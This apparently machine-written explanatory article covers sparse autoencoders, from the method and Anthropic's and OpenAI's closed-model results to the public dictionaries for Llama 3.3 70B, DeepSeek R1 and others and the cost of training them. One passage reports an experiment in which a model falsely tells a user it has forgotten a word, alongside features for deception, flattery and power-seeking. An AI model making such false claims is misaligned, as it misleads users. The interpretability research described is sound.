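# Sparse autoencoders trained by independent groups on large open-weight language models

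## How a sparse autoencoder works, and what was claimed for it on closed models

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few parts chosen from a large set. The set is called the dictionary, each part is called a feature, and the number of features is the dictionary's width. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find out which concepts are active in a language model at a given word, and sometimes to change what the model writes next.

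Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic first tried to explain language models one neuron (a single unit of the network) at a time, but found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Sparse autoencoders came out of this problem, and in 2023 they gave much more specific units on small models. In May 2024 *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a deployed model that is closed, meaning only its developer can inspect its parameters. A month later *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues) did the same for OpenAI's GPT-4.

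Nobody outside the two companies could repeat this work. Other groups have since trained sparse autoencoders on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best known is Goodfire, an interpretability company that has trained them on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1. Outsiders can therefore study the same questions in models they can inspect themselves.

### More concepts than dimensions

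Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. In Llama 3.3 70B, this vector has 8,192 numbers and runs through 80 layers, so everything one layer passes to the next about a token has to fit into those 8,192 numbers.

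Most work on sparse autoencoders assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that a token's vector extends further along that direction the more strongly the concept is present. A space of 8,192 dimensions has room for only 8,192 directions at right angles to each other, but a model that can name streets in most parts of London clearly needs more than a few thousand concepts.

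Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this on very small networks, but cautioned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones.

A model can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that few are active at once. Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√8192, or 0.011, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. If 120 other features of equal strength are active on the same token, their overlaps partly cancel, and the total interference is roughly √120 × 0.011, or about 12% of the strength of the feature being read. With 65,000 active, the interference would be almost three times as strong as that feature. Real features can interfere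 more than random ones because related concepts have similar directions. Templeton and colleagues, for example, found directions for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, explains that a nonlinear decoder can suppress small and rare interference when recovering features, but that it shrinks their true values in doing so. To recover every combination of active features, a purely linear readout needs far more dimensions, and the number it needs grows nearly with the square of the number of active features.

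### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Call the residual-stream vector of one token x. The encoder gives each feature i a strength on that token:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a vector as long as x, the dot product measures how far x extends along it, and bᵢ is a single number that acts as a threshold. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then builds an approximation of x out of the strengths:

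x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The sum runs over the whole dictionary, dᵢ is the direction of feature i in activation space, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts e, b, c and d together, over a very large number of tokens, to make this loss as small as possible on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, usually called the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, so a higher λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length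 of every direction.

Nobody chooses in advance which concepts the network will learn. After training, another language model usually writes a label for each feature based on the texts on which it fires. The loss doesn't measure whether a feature makes sense to a person. Templeton and colleagues call the loss a proxy for what they want and say they have no ground truth to check it against.

The L1 penalty is known to shrink feature strengths. For a single feature with a direction of length 1 and a true strength s, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. Every active strength therefore comes out too low by λ/2, and any strength below λ/2 becomes zero. Gao and colleagues avoided this with a rule called TopK, in which the encoder keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The penalty is then unnecessary, and the loss is just ‖x − x̂‖². The drawback is that every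 token gets exactly k features, however simple or complicated it is.

### One token through Llama 3.3 70B

Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, from January 2025, describes a dictionary for layer 50 of the 70B model. It has 65,536 features, eight for every dimension of the residual stream.

Suppose the model is reading a sentence about San Francisco and has reached the token "Bridge". At layer 50, the residual stream for that token is a vector of 8,192 numbers. The encoder compares it with 65,536 vectors, one per feature, and gives each feature a score. ReLU turns nearly all the scores into zeros. On average, 121 features per token have nonzero scores, about one in 540. The decoder multiplies each of these features' directions, also vectors of 8,192 numbers, by the feature's score. It then adds the results and the constant vector to produce a new vector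 of 8,192 numbers. The encoder and decoder weight matrices together hold a little over a billion parameters, which is small only relative to the model's 70 billion.

The result is a short list of features, each with a strength. For "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest features in the largest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

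The figure of 121 is the dictionary's L0, the average number of active features per token. A low L0 makes for short lists, but it is easy to get one by rebuilding the vector badly, so it means little without a measure of reconstruction error. Here the literature uses several scales, and they give very different impressions. Templeton and colleagues report that their dictionaries, with fewer than 300 features active per token, explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which could leave as much as a third unexplained. Another method puts x̂ into the model in place of x and measures how much worse the model predicts text. With ℓ for the prediction loss, the share of performance that survives is

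1 − (ℓ with x̂ − ℓ with x) / (ℓ with zeros − ℓ with x)

On this scale the GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2%. Gao and colleagues distrust the number because filling the residual stream with zeros damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They prefer to estimate how much pretraining compute would produce a model with the same loss. By that measure the same dictionary looks badly lossy, since GPT-4 running on its reconstructed activations had the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

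### Steering

The decoder also gives a way to intervene. Write ε for the part of the vector that the dictionary misses, so that x = x̂ + ε. Now pick one feature, with direction d and current strength f(x), and set its strength to some other value v. The decoder is a plain sum, so only one term changes, and ε stays where it was. The new vector is x + (v − f(x))d, or

x' = x + αd

with α = v − f(x). The later layers carry on from x' as if the model had produced it. A negative α pushes the model away from the concept. Anthropic's experiments held v fixed at every token, which makes α vary a little from token to token; a simpler version adds the same α everywhere.

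The effect depends heavily on the size of α. Templeton and colleagues measured v in multiples of the highest strength that the feature had reached in their training text, and mostly worked between −10 and 10. They usually had to go beyond the natural range to see interesting effects, perhaps because several related features fire together in ordinary text and the experiment changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to repeat a single token forever. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from September 2024, used a narrower range on the smaller Llama 3 8B, between the observed maximum and its negative. A result at ten times the maximum shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on that direction, because the model never reaches that state by itself.

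### What Anthropic and OpenAI claimed

Both papers studied models that newer ones have long since replaced. Anthropic trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI trained one of 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Four claims from this work can be tested on open-weight models.

1. Dictionaries contain features for abstract concepts, and many of these work across languages. Templeton and colleagues found a Golden Gate Bridge feature that fired on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and on pictures of it, although the dictionary had learned from text alone.
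2. Features have causal effects. When researchers turn one up or down, the model's behaviour changes in the way the feature's description predicts. With the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.
3. Some features concern safety: deception, secrecy, power-seeking, flattery, insecure code, biological weapons. Anthropic hoped that such features might one day help to detect or prevent the behaviour they stand for.
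4. Rarer concepts get features of their own as width grows. Anthropic tied this to how often a concept appears in the training text, and Gao and colleagues found that most of their measures of feature quality improved with width.

All four claims come from Anthropic's paper. OpenAI's paper supports the last claim well and the first loosely. It mentions steering only as an application for others to study, so the causal and safety claims rested on one company's work with one model.

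Anthropic found good evidence for abstract features in the cases it chose to examine. Claude 3 Opus graded about 1,000 activations for each of four features with straightforward meanings, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations fitted the descriptions well, and weak ones less well. In a further test, randomly chosen features were easier to explain than randomly chosen neurons. It proved much harder to measure whether a feature fires every time its concept appears. Descriptions can also mislead. Gao and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", which can earn a high score for the description "stop". They also wrote that a large fraction of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single concept.

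The most persuasive evidence for steering is a feature for errors in code, because raising and lowering it had opposite effects. The feature fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When Anthropic's researchers set it to three times its maximum on correct code, the model output a false error message. When they set it to minus five times its maximum on code with a bug, the model printed the result the code would have given without the bug. They also compared features with steering vectors, which take less compute and which they made by subtracting the model's activations on one or two contrasting examples. In most of the seven cases they tried, the steering vector failed where the feature had worked. But they had picked those cases because steering with the feature had succeeded, which biases the comparison in the feature's favor, and they limited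 their conclusion to situations with very few examples.

The deception result came from a single prompt. A user asks the model to forget a word, and the model claims to have done so, though its architecture makes this impossible. One of the features active just before the reply represented internal conflicts and dilemmas. When the researchers set it to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. A feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect. The demonstration leaves open whether either feature would separate true from false statements across many conversations. Templeton and colleagues noted that a model can know about lies without telling any, and their work did not establish that any feature was of practical use for safety.

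The claim about width has the strongest numerical support. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. They then counted how often the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods occurred in a stand-in for the training text. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature if it appeared slightly less often than once per N tokens, where N is the number of live features, meaning those that fire at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest dictionary, 65% of features were dead, which left about 12 million live ones. Larger dictionaries also divided concepts that smaller ones already had into finer features. The 1-million-feature dictionary had one San Francisco feature, the 4-million-feature dictionary had two, and the 34-million-feature dictionary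 had eleven.

### What "comparable size" can mean

No published figure shows that Llama 3.3 70B is about as large as Claude 3 Sonnet, so their sizes are not a reason to consider it a fair test of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic withheld Sonnet's size for safety and competitive reasons, and left the units off some of its plots. OpenAI has not published a parameter count for GPT-4.

| Model | Parameters | Layer the dictionary reads | Width |
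|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | unpublished | middle | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 |
| GPT-4 | unpublished | five sixths of the way through | 16 million |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 50 of 80 | 65,536 |

Parameter counts are of limited use for comparing the sizes of models. DeepSeek R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. It has 671 billion parameters, almost ten times as many as Llama 3.3 70B, but only about 37 billion of them are used for any one token, about half of Llama's total. Its residual stream, the vector that a sparse autoencoder reads, holds 7,168 numbers, slightly fewer than Llama's 8,192.

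One could instead call two models comparable if they get similar scores on the same public tests. This is reasonable for claims about behaviour, such as whether a model capable enough to deceive has a feature for deception, but test scores are weak evidence of how many concepts the residual stream carries or how tightly the model packs them.

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture. With 32 features active per token, the larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. A dictionary of a given width therefore reconstructs a larger model's activations less accurately, and a fair comparison between models would have to match reconstruction error, measured on the same scale, as well as width.

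No such matching exists for Llama 3.3 70B and the closed models. Goodfire's dictionary is 16 times narrower than Anthropic's smallest and 512 times narrower than its largest. If Anthropic's rule about live features carried over, the Llama dictionary would tend to have dedicated features only for concepts that appear at least about once in 65,000 tokens, compared with once in 12 million for the largest Claude dictionary. The rule comes from one model and from text that resembled its pretraining data, so the Llama figure is rough. Still, if the Llama dictionary has no feature for a rare concept, its narrow width is the first explanation to consider, before any difference between the two models.

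## Which dictionaries exist for large open-weight models, who made them and who can use them

Fewer public dictionaries exist for larger models. For models of 70 billion parameters or more, Goodfire has published dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1, and a group called qresearch has published one for a version of Llama that DeepSeek retrained to reason. Individual researchers have trained dictionaries on some models of 20 to 32 billion parameters. Andy Arditi trained several on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Bartosz Cywinski trained one on Olmo 3 32B from the Allen Institute for AI, and Adam Karvonen trained one on Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, have published dictionaries for much smaller models.

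Google DeepMind and Alibaba have trained dictionaries on their own open-weight models, Gemma and Qwen. These dictionaries are not independent work, since each developer chose the layers and the training text, but anyone can download them and the models.

Most of the files are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Neuronpedia, an open-source website for looking inside language models, lets visitors browse many of the dictionaries without downloading anything. The table runs from the largest model to the smallest, with the developers' own releases at the end. A dash marks a setting missing from the public listings.

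| Maker | Model | Parameters | Layer | Width | L0 | Training text | Released | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Kimi K2 Thinking | about 1 trillion | one layer | — | — | 3 billion tokens | no | demonstration only |
| Goodfire | DeepSeek R1, general reasoning | 671B | 37 | at least 24,186 | — | Goodfire's own reasoning data | April 2025 | weights, database of examples |
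| Goodfire | DeepSeek R1, mathematics | 671B | 37 | 28,672 | 128 | OpenR1-Math | April 2025 | weights, database of examples |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70B | 50 | 65,536 | 121 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | January 2025 | weights, Neuronpedia |
| qresearch | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70B | 48 | — | — | — | January 2025 | weights |
| Bartosz Cywinski | Olmo 3 32B | 32B | 32 | about 131,000 | — | — | May 2026 | weights, Neuronpedia (browsing only) |
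| Adam Karvonen | Qwen3 32B | 32B | 32 | about 65,000 | — | — | May 2026 | Neuronpedia (browsing only) |
| Andy Arditi | gpt-oss-20b | 20B | several, including 7 and 11 | about 131,000 | — | — | September 2025 | weights, Neuronpedia |
| OpenMOSS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8B | several, including 15 and 23 | 32,768 | — | OpenR1-Math, alone or mixed with SlimPajama | February 2025 | weights, Neuronpedia |
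| EleutherAI | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5B | includes 10 | 65,536 | 32 | — | January 2025 | weights |
| Alibaba (Qwen-Scope) | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 1.7B to 35B | all | 32,000 to 131,000 | 50 or 100 | Alibaba's own | May 2026 | weights, Neuronpedia |
| Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope) | Gemma 2 family | 2B to 27B | all for 2B and 9B, selected layers for 27B | — | — | Google's own | 2024 | weights, Neuronpedia |
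| Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope 2) | Gemma 3 family | 270M to 27B | all | — | — | Google's own | 2025 | weights, Neuronpedia |

The lower limit on the size of R1's general-reasoning dictionary is the highest feature number among the examples in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, Goodfire's announcement of the R1 dictionaries. The mathematics dictionary has 28,672 features, four for each of the 7,168 numbers in R1's residual stream, according to Goodfire's configuration file. The general-reasoning dictionary may well be the same size.

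### How the independent releases differ from the developers' own

Independent releases for large models usually cover one layer. *Qwen-Scope* (Boyi Deng, Xu Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes dictionaries that Alibaba's researchers trained on every layer of seven models, in 14 groups, two for each model. The 12 groups for the models other than the 35-billion-parameter one contain 464 dictionaries. Because the dictionaries cover every layer, a researcher can follow a concept through a Qwen model from layer to layer. For Llama 3.3 70B, dictionaries exist only for layer 50, so a feature missing there may mean only that the model represents the concept elsewhere.

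Goodfire's December 2024 post *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* suggests that steering works best with dictionaries trained on layers around the middle of a model, while classification probably works better with those from early or late layers, depending on the task.

Alibaba's dictionaries are also wide for the size of their models. Most have 16 features for every dimension of the residual stream. The widest has 64, which gives 131,072 features for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Goodfire's ratio is eight for Llama and four for the R1 mathematics dictionary. R1 has about 22 times as many parameters as that Qwen model, but its dictionary is less than a quarter as wide. Goodfire trained it on mathematics alone, so it doesn't need features for other subjects, but it is poorly suited to finding concepts outside mathematics. Goodfire may also have wanted small dictionaries,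 since it reports that narrower and sparser ones than usual are better for steering, though probably worse for classification.

The dictionaries also differ in their training text. Goodfire trained its Llama dictionary on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. Google and Alibaba used proprietary text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) criticizes Qwen-Scope partly for this reason. It introduces another set of dictionaries for Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web pages, so that others could repeat the work.

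They also object that Qwen-Scope mostly covers base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to follow instructions. Of the seven models, only the 27-billion-parameter one is instruction-tuned. Alibaba's Qwen team considers it reasonable in most situations to use a base model's dictionary on later versions of that model. That may be true for many concepts, such as place names or programming languages, but it is a riskier assumption for anything that instruction training changes, such as how an assistant refuses a request or describes itself. Goodfire's Llama dictionary avoids the problem because it was trained on the instruction-tuned model, using chat data, but Cywinski's Olmo dictionary comes from the base model.

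### Kimi K2 Thinking has no public dictionary

The largest model in the table is Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters. The model is open, but its dictionary is not. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer of the model in a single overnight run, training a sparse autoencoder on them, and using it to turn features up and down while the model was reasoning.

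The post shows some features and steering results and points to a demonstration, but it doesn't provide the weights. They aren't in Goodfire's public Hugging Face collection either. The six models there are the two Llama dictionaries, the R1 release, a dictionary for layer 15 of gpt-oss-20b that Goodfire made for a hackathon, and two for models that don't process ordinary language (the genomic model Evo 2 and the image generator SDXL Turbo). The latest update to any of the six was in August 2025.

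Outsiders can download Kimi K2 Thinking and, with enough hardware, could train their own dictionary on it. But only Goodfire can examine the dictionary it trained, so outsiders can't check the features or measure how much of the model's activity the dictionary misses. For now, they have to rely on Goodfire's report, much as they rely on Anthropic's for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Dictionaries named "R1" that read other models

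Several dictionaries with "DeepSeek R1" in their names were trained on distilled models rather than on the 671-billion-parameter R1. DeepSeek released six of these distilled models alongside R1 in January 2025. It made them by further training existing Qwen and Llama models on text R1 generated. They reason at length as R1 does, but each keeps the architecture and much of the knowledge of the model it started from.

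EleutherAI's dictionary is for the smallest of these, a 1.5-billion-parameter model built on Qwen. R1 has almost 450 times as many parameters. OpenMOSS's release, Llama Scope R1, is for an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama. The qresearch dictionary is for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is clearly large, but it too is a retrained Llama. Among the releases in the table, only Goodfire's two are for R1 itself.

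A feature from one of these dictionaries can't be used directly in R1. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a feature's direction is a list of 1,536 numbers, but R1's residual stream has 7,168, so the two can't be added. Even when two models have residual streams of the same length, the same direction can represent different things in each. Features are most likely to match between the 70-billion-parameter distilled model and Llama 3.3 70B, because DeepSeek made the distilled model from Llama 3.3 70B. But qresearch used layer 48 and Goodfire used layer 50, and the features in their dictionaries probably won't match one to one because the dictionaries were trained separately.

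The distilled models have the advantage of being easy to run, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model fits on an ordinary graphics card. *Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is a typical use. It applies EleutherAI's dictionary to school mathematics problems and finds some features that fire on a few specific tokens and others that respond most strongly to tokens with no obvious connection. The post presents these findings as preliminary and includes no formal statistics.

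For the same model, OpenMOSS's release also includes some dictionaries trained on an even mix of general text (SlimPajama) and mathematical reasoning (OpenR1-Math), and others trained on mathematical reasoning alone. Researchers can compare the two sets to see which features depend on the training text, which they can't do with Goodfire's R1 dictionaries. The results apply to small models that imitate R1, and someone would have to repeat the comparison on R1 to find out whether they hold there.

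### EleutherAI's part

The public listings include no EleutherAI dictionary for a model above 27 billion parameters. Its Neuronpedia entry is for Llama 3.1 8B, and its Hugging Face collection includes dictionaries for a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and for its own Pythia models, some as small as 70 million parameters. A dictionary for a larger model may exist unlisted, but EleutherAI has contributed to this field mainly through software and methods.

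Training a dictionary on a small model no longer takes a specialist team, because other groups can use EleutherAI's library, sparsify. For *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used it to train dictionaries on two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. They kept the library's default configuration and chose only the layers for each model. They trained on a sample of the pretraining data of SmolLM2, a small open model, that EleutherAI had published for this kind of work.

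Labelling is a separate problem, because no group has time to read the examples for 65,536 features. In July 2024 EleutherAI released open-source software that automates it. Gonçalo Paulo, Alex Mallen, Caden Juang and Nora Belrose followed the software with a conference paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a paper on inferring a feature's role from the model's weights, cites both the software and the 2025 paper.

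EleutherAI has also argued for a different kind of dictionary, the transcoder. Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP, a sub-network that processes one token at a time. Instead of rebuilding the vector it receives, a transcoder takes the vector x that goes into the MLP and predicts the vector y that comes out:

ŷ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + Wx

The strengths and directions work as in a sparse autoencoder, but the training loss is ‖y − ŷ‖², and each feature represents part of what the MLP does to its input. The last term makes this a skip transcoder. Its matrix W maps the input directly to the output, so the features only have to account for what a linear map can't. Paulo, Belrose and Stepan Shabalin argued for the method in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025).

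EleutherAI published skip transcoders for the first 15 MLPs of the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each has 65,536 features and was trained on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They leave between 1% and 37% of the variance unexplained, so users need to check the figure for the layer they are studying. All of Goodfire's dictionaries for Llama and R1 are ordinary sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. Google's two Gemma releases include transcoders, so people who want to study transcoders on a larger model can use Gemma, at up to 27 billion parameters.

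### The features Goodfire removed

Before publishing its Llama dictionaries, Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features from the 70B dictionary and about 30% from the Llama 3.1 8B dictionary. Both figures include dead features. According to Goodfire, most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes and reflected parts of the LMSYS conversations.

In the 70B dictionary, 3.5% is about 2,300 features. Goodfire's file is 4.3 GB, the size of 65,536 complete features at four bytes per number, so Goodfire probably blanked the removed features without renumbering the others.

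Goodfire counted harmful and dead features together, so its figures don't show how many it removed for being harmful. The 30% of features removed from the 8B dictionary could have been mostly dead or mostly harmful. At most 3.5% of the features in the 70B dictionary were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary.

Goodfire's removals matter to anyone looking for the safety-related features that Anthropic reported in Claude 3 Sonnet. If a search of the Llama dictionary finds no feature for violent crime, Goodfire may have deleted it. If a feature for flattery or deception is missing, the dictionary probably never learned one, since Goodfire describes the removed material as mostly about crime. This can't be confirmed without a list of what was removed. Goodfire doesn't mention removing anything from the R1 dictionaries.

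Goodfire invites safety researchers who need the features it removed to request them by email. When it released the dictionaries, it argued that publishing them would not meaningfully raise the risk of biological weapons or mass persuasion, because the underlying models weren't capable enough. The Llama weights and the LMSYS conversations are both available, so a determined person with enough hardware can train a dictionary with nothing removed. The removals mostly affect researchers who rely on the public file.

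### Running the models, and the end of Goodfire's API

The dictionaries are small. The Llama one takes up 4.3 GB, while Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. R1 needs about 671 GB even at one byte per parameter, which is more than the combined memory of eight 80 GB graphics processors, so hardly any independent researcher can run it.

Goodfire published its R1 dictionaries with databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Anyone with a laptop can read these texts and judge what a feature seems to respond to, but can't use the databases to try the feature on a new sentence, find out how often it misses its concept, or steer the model. The strongest examples also make a feature look more specific to one concept than it is, as Anthropic's tests on Claude 3 Sonnet showed.

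Goodfire first uploaded an incorrect version of its general-reasoning dictionary for R1, which it calls "logic", and replaced it on 17 April 2025, within days of the release. An encoder turns any vector of the right length into scores, so the wrong file could have run without an error and returned meaningless features. Any analysis that used the original file needs to be repeated with the corrected one.

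Goodfire at first offered an easier way to work with Llama's features, a hosted service called Ember. Ember ran the model, and its API let users search the feature labels, read activations and steer the model. A tool called AutoSteer chose features and their strengths from a description of the behaviour a user wanted. In February 2026 Goodfire announced that it had deprecated the demo and the API.

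The weights are still public, but Goodfire had offered the labels through Ember, and the Llama dictionary's file listing shows only the weights, a short configuration file and a description. Studies that chose features by Ember's labels, or let AutoSteer choose them, are now hard to repeat exactly, even though the dictionary hasn't changed.

Neuronpedia has taken over part of this role. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site, and its funders include Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. In November 2025 it added Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, then the largest model it had supported. Visitors can browse the features with automatic labels, which may differ from Ember's, or enter their own text to see which features it activates. The site added steering on 22 November.

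At launch, a request could include up to four prompts of at most 256 tokens each, enough for a sentence or a short exchange but not for a long conversation or an AI agent's transcript. Anyone can also download the labels and feature pages, so they would remain available if the hosting ended.

Neuronpedia offers less for the other large models. It doesn't list R1 itself. For Olmo 3 32B and Qwen3 32B, it shows the features but doesn't run the model, so visitors can only read stored examples. It supports Arditi's dictionaries for gpt-oss-20b more fully, including by computing activations on a user's own text.

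Goodfire's Llama dictionary is under Meta's Llama 3.3 community licence, and the R1 dictionaries are under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Alibaba is stricter with Qwen-Scope. It forbids using the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for anything other than scientific research, or to produce harmful content, including material that violates "socialist core values". Anyone who breaks these terms automatically loses permission to use the tools, and Alibaba reserves the right to interpret the terms.

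## Collecting activations and training a dictionary at 70 billion parameters and above

To make a dictionary, researchers run a language model over a large body of text and save one layer's residual-stream vector for every token. They shuffle the vectors, train a sparse autoencoder on them, and check how sparse and accurate it is. Goodfire described this procedure for Llama 3 8B in September 2024 and later used broadly the same one for Llama 3.3 70B. At the widths Goodfire chose, the sparse autoencoder is a small network regardless of which language model it is trained on. But as the language model grows, it gets much harder to run the model and to move the vectors fast enough to keep the processors busy.

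### Choosing the text

A dictionary can only learn concepts that appear in its training text. Goodfire trained dictionaries for Llama 3 8B on chatbot conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, on web pages, and on mixtures of chat, instructions and web pages. The web pages produced interesting features, but these were less useful in conversation. Goodfire thinks this is because many features that shape an assistant's replies fire on the special tokens that mark chat turns, which web pages lack. The mixtures produced a wider variety of features, but far more of them were dead or almost never fired, and the others seemed worse for steering even when their meaning was clear.

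Goodfire suspects that a feature becomes readable before it becomes useful for steering. If so, spreading a fixed amount of text over more subjects leaves each feature undertrained. The comparison rests partly on Goodfire's impressions of a small model, and Goodfire hasn't reported a similar comparison for the 70B model.

The choice of training text may matter less for reconstruction. For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with general text, then tested them on the instruction-tuned version with 4,000 chat histories. Replacing the activations at layer 15 with their reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the instruction-tuned one. They caution that predicting chat may be a more forgiving task. The test also doesn't measure whether the dictionaries contain the features for chat behaviour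 that Goodfire wanted.

Dictionaries for larger models need more training text. According to Goodfire, tens of millions of tokens are enough for a useful dictionary on a small model, but Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions. Google DeepMind used 4 to 16 billion tokens for each dictionary in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), even though the models had only 2 to 27 billion parameters.

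Goodfire's posts don't report how many tokens it used for Llama 3.3 70B. If the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M average 500 to 1,000 tokens, the dataset contains 0.5 to 1 billion tokens, well short of what Google used for a 2-billion-parameter model. Goodfire lists the comparatively limited dataset as one reason its dictionaries capture only a fraction of what the model computes.

LMSYS-Chat-1M also dates from 2023, so its replies come from older chatbots. Unless Goodfire regenerated them, it collected Llama 3.3's activations on other models' answers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) avoided this for Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models. The team took only the users' prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another open collection, generated new answers with each Gemma model, and continued training the base model's dictionaries on the resulting conversations.

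For R1, Goodfire used reasoning text alone, so those dictionaries are a poor place to look for features of casual conversation.

### Capturing one layer

At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 GB, so one graphics processor (GPU) can hold both the model and a dictionary being trained. He et al. could train each of their dictionaries on a single Nvidia A100. Llama 3.3 70B takes up 140 GB and has to be split across several GPUs, which makes it harder to copy out a complete activation vector.

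Capturing a second layer in the same run adds little computation, because the model passes through every layer anyway. But it doubles the data to move and store, and each layer needs its own dictionary. Google has still done this for multiple layers. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 dictionaries, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. They used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes (22,500 TB) of activations. For the Gemma 3 release, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes and trained over a trillion dictionary parameters. No independent group has published work close to this scale for a model of 70 billion parameters.

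Goodfire chose layer 50 of 80 in Llama and layer 37 of 61 in R1, both about 60% of the way through. Activations from a single layer can show which concepts are present there but not where they came from, and they may contain only part of a concept. On Llama 3 8B, Goodfire noticed that steering with some features worked reliably, while steering with others that looked very similar had little or no effect. It suggested that the model may spread a feature over several layers, so that later layers would still add the rest of the feature unchanged after the intervention.

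A dictionary that reads many layers together could recover such features, but if each feature can write to every later layer, the number of parameters grows with the square of the layer count. McDougall and colleagues split the weights across many devices to handle this growth, and for Gemma 3 models of 4 billion parameters and above they limited their multi-layer dictionaries to four layers.

### Storing or streaming the vectors

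One activation from Llama 3.3 70B is a vector of 8,192 numbers. At 16 bits per number, it takes up 16.4 KB, so a billion activations take up 16.4 TB.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Bits per number | Bytes per token | Tokens | Total for one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 16 | 8,192 | 1 billion | 8.2 TB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8,192 | 16 | 16,384 | 1 billion | 16.4 TB |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7,168 | 16 | 14,336 | 1 billion | 14.3 TB |
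| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7,168 | 16 | 14,336 | 3 billion | 43.0 TB |
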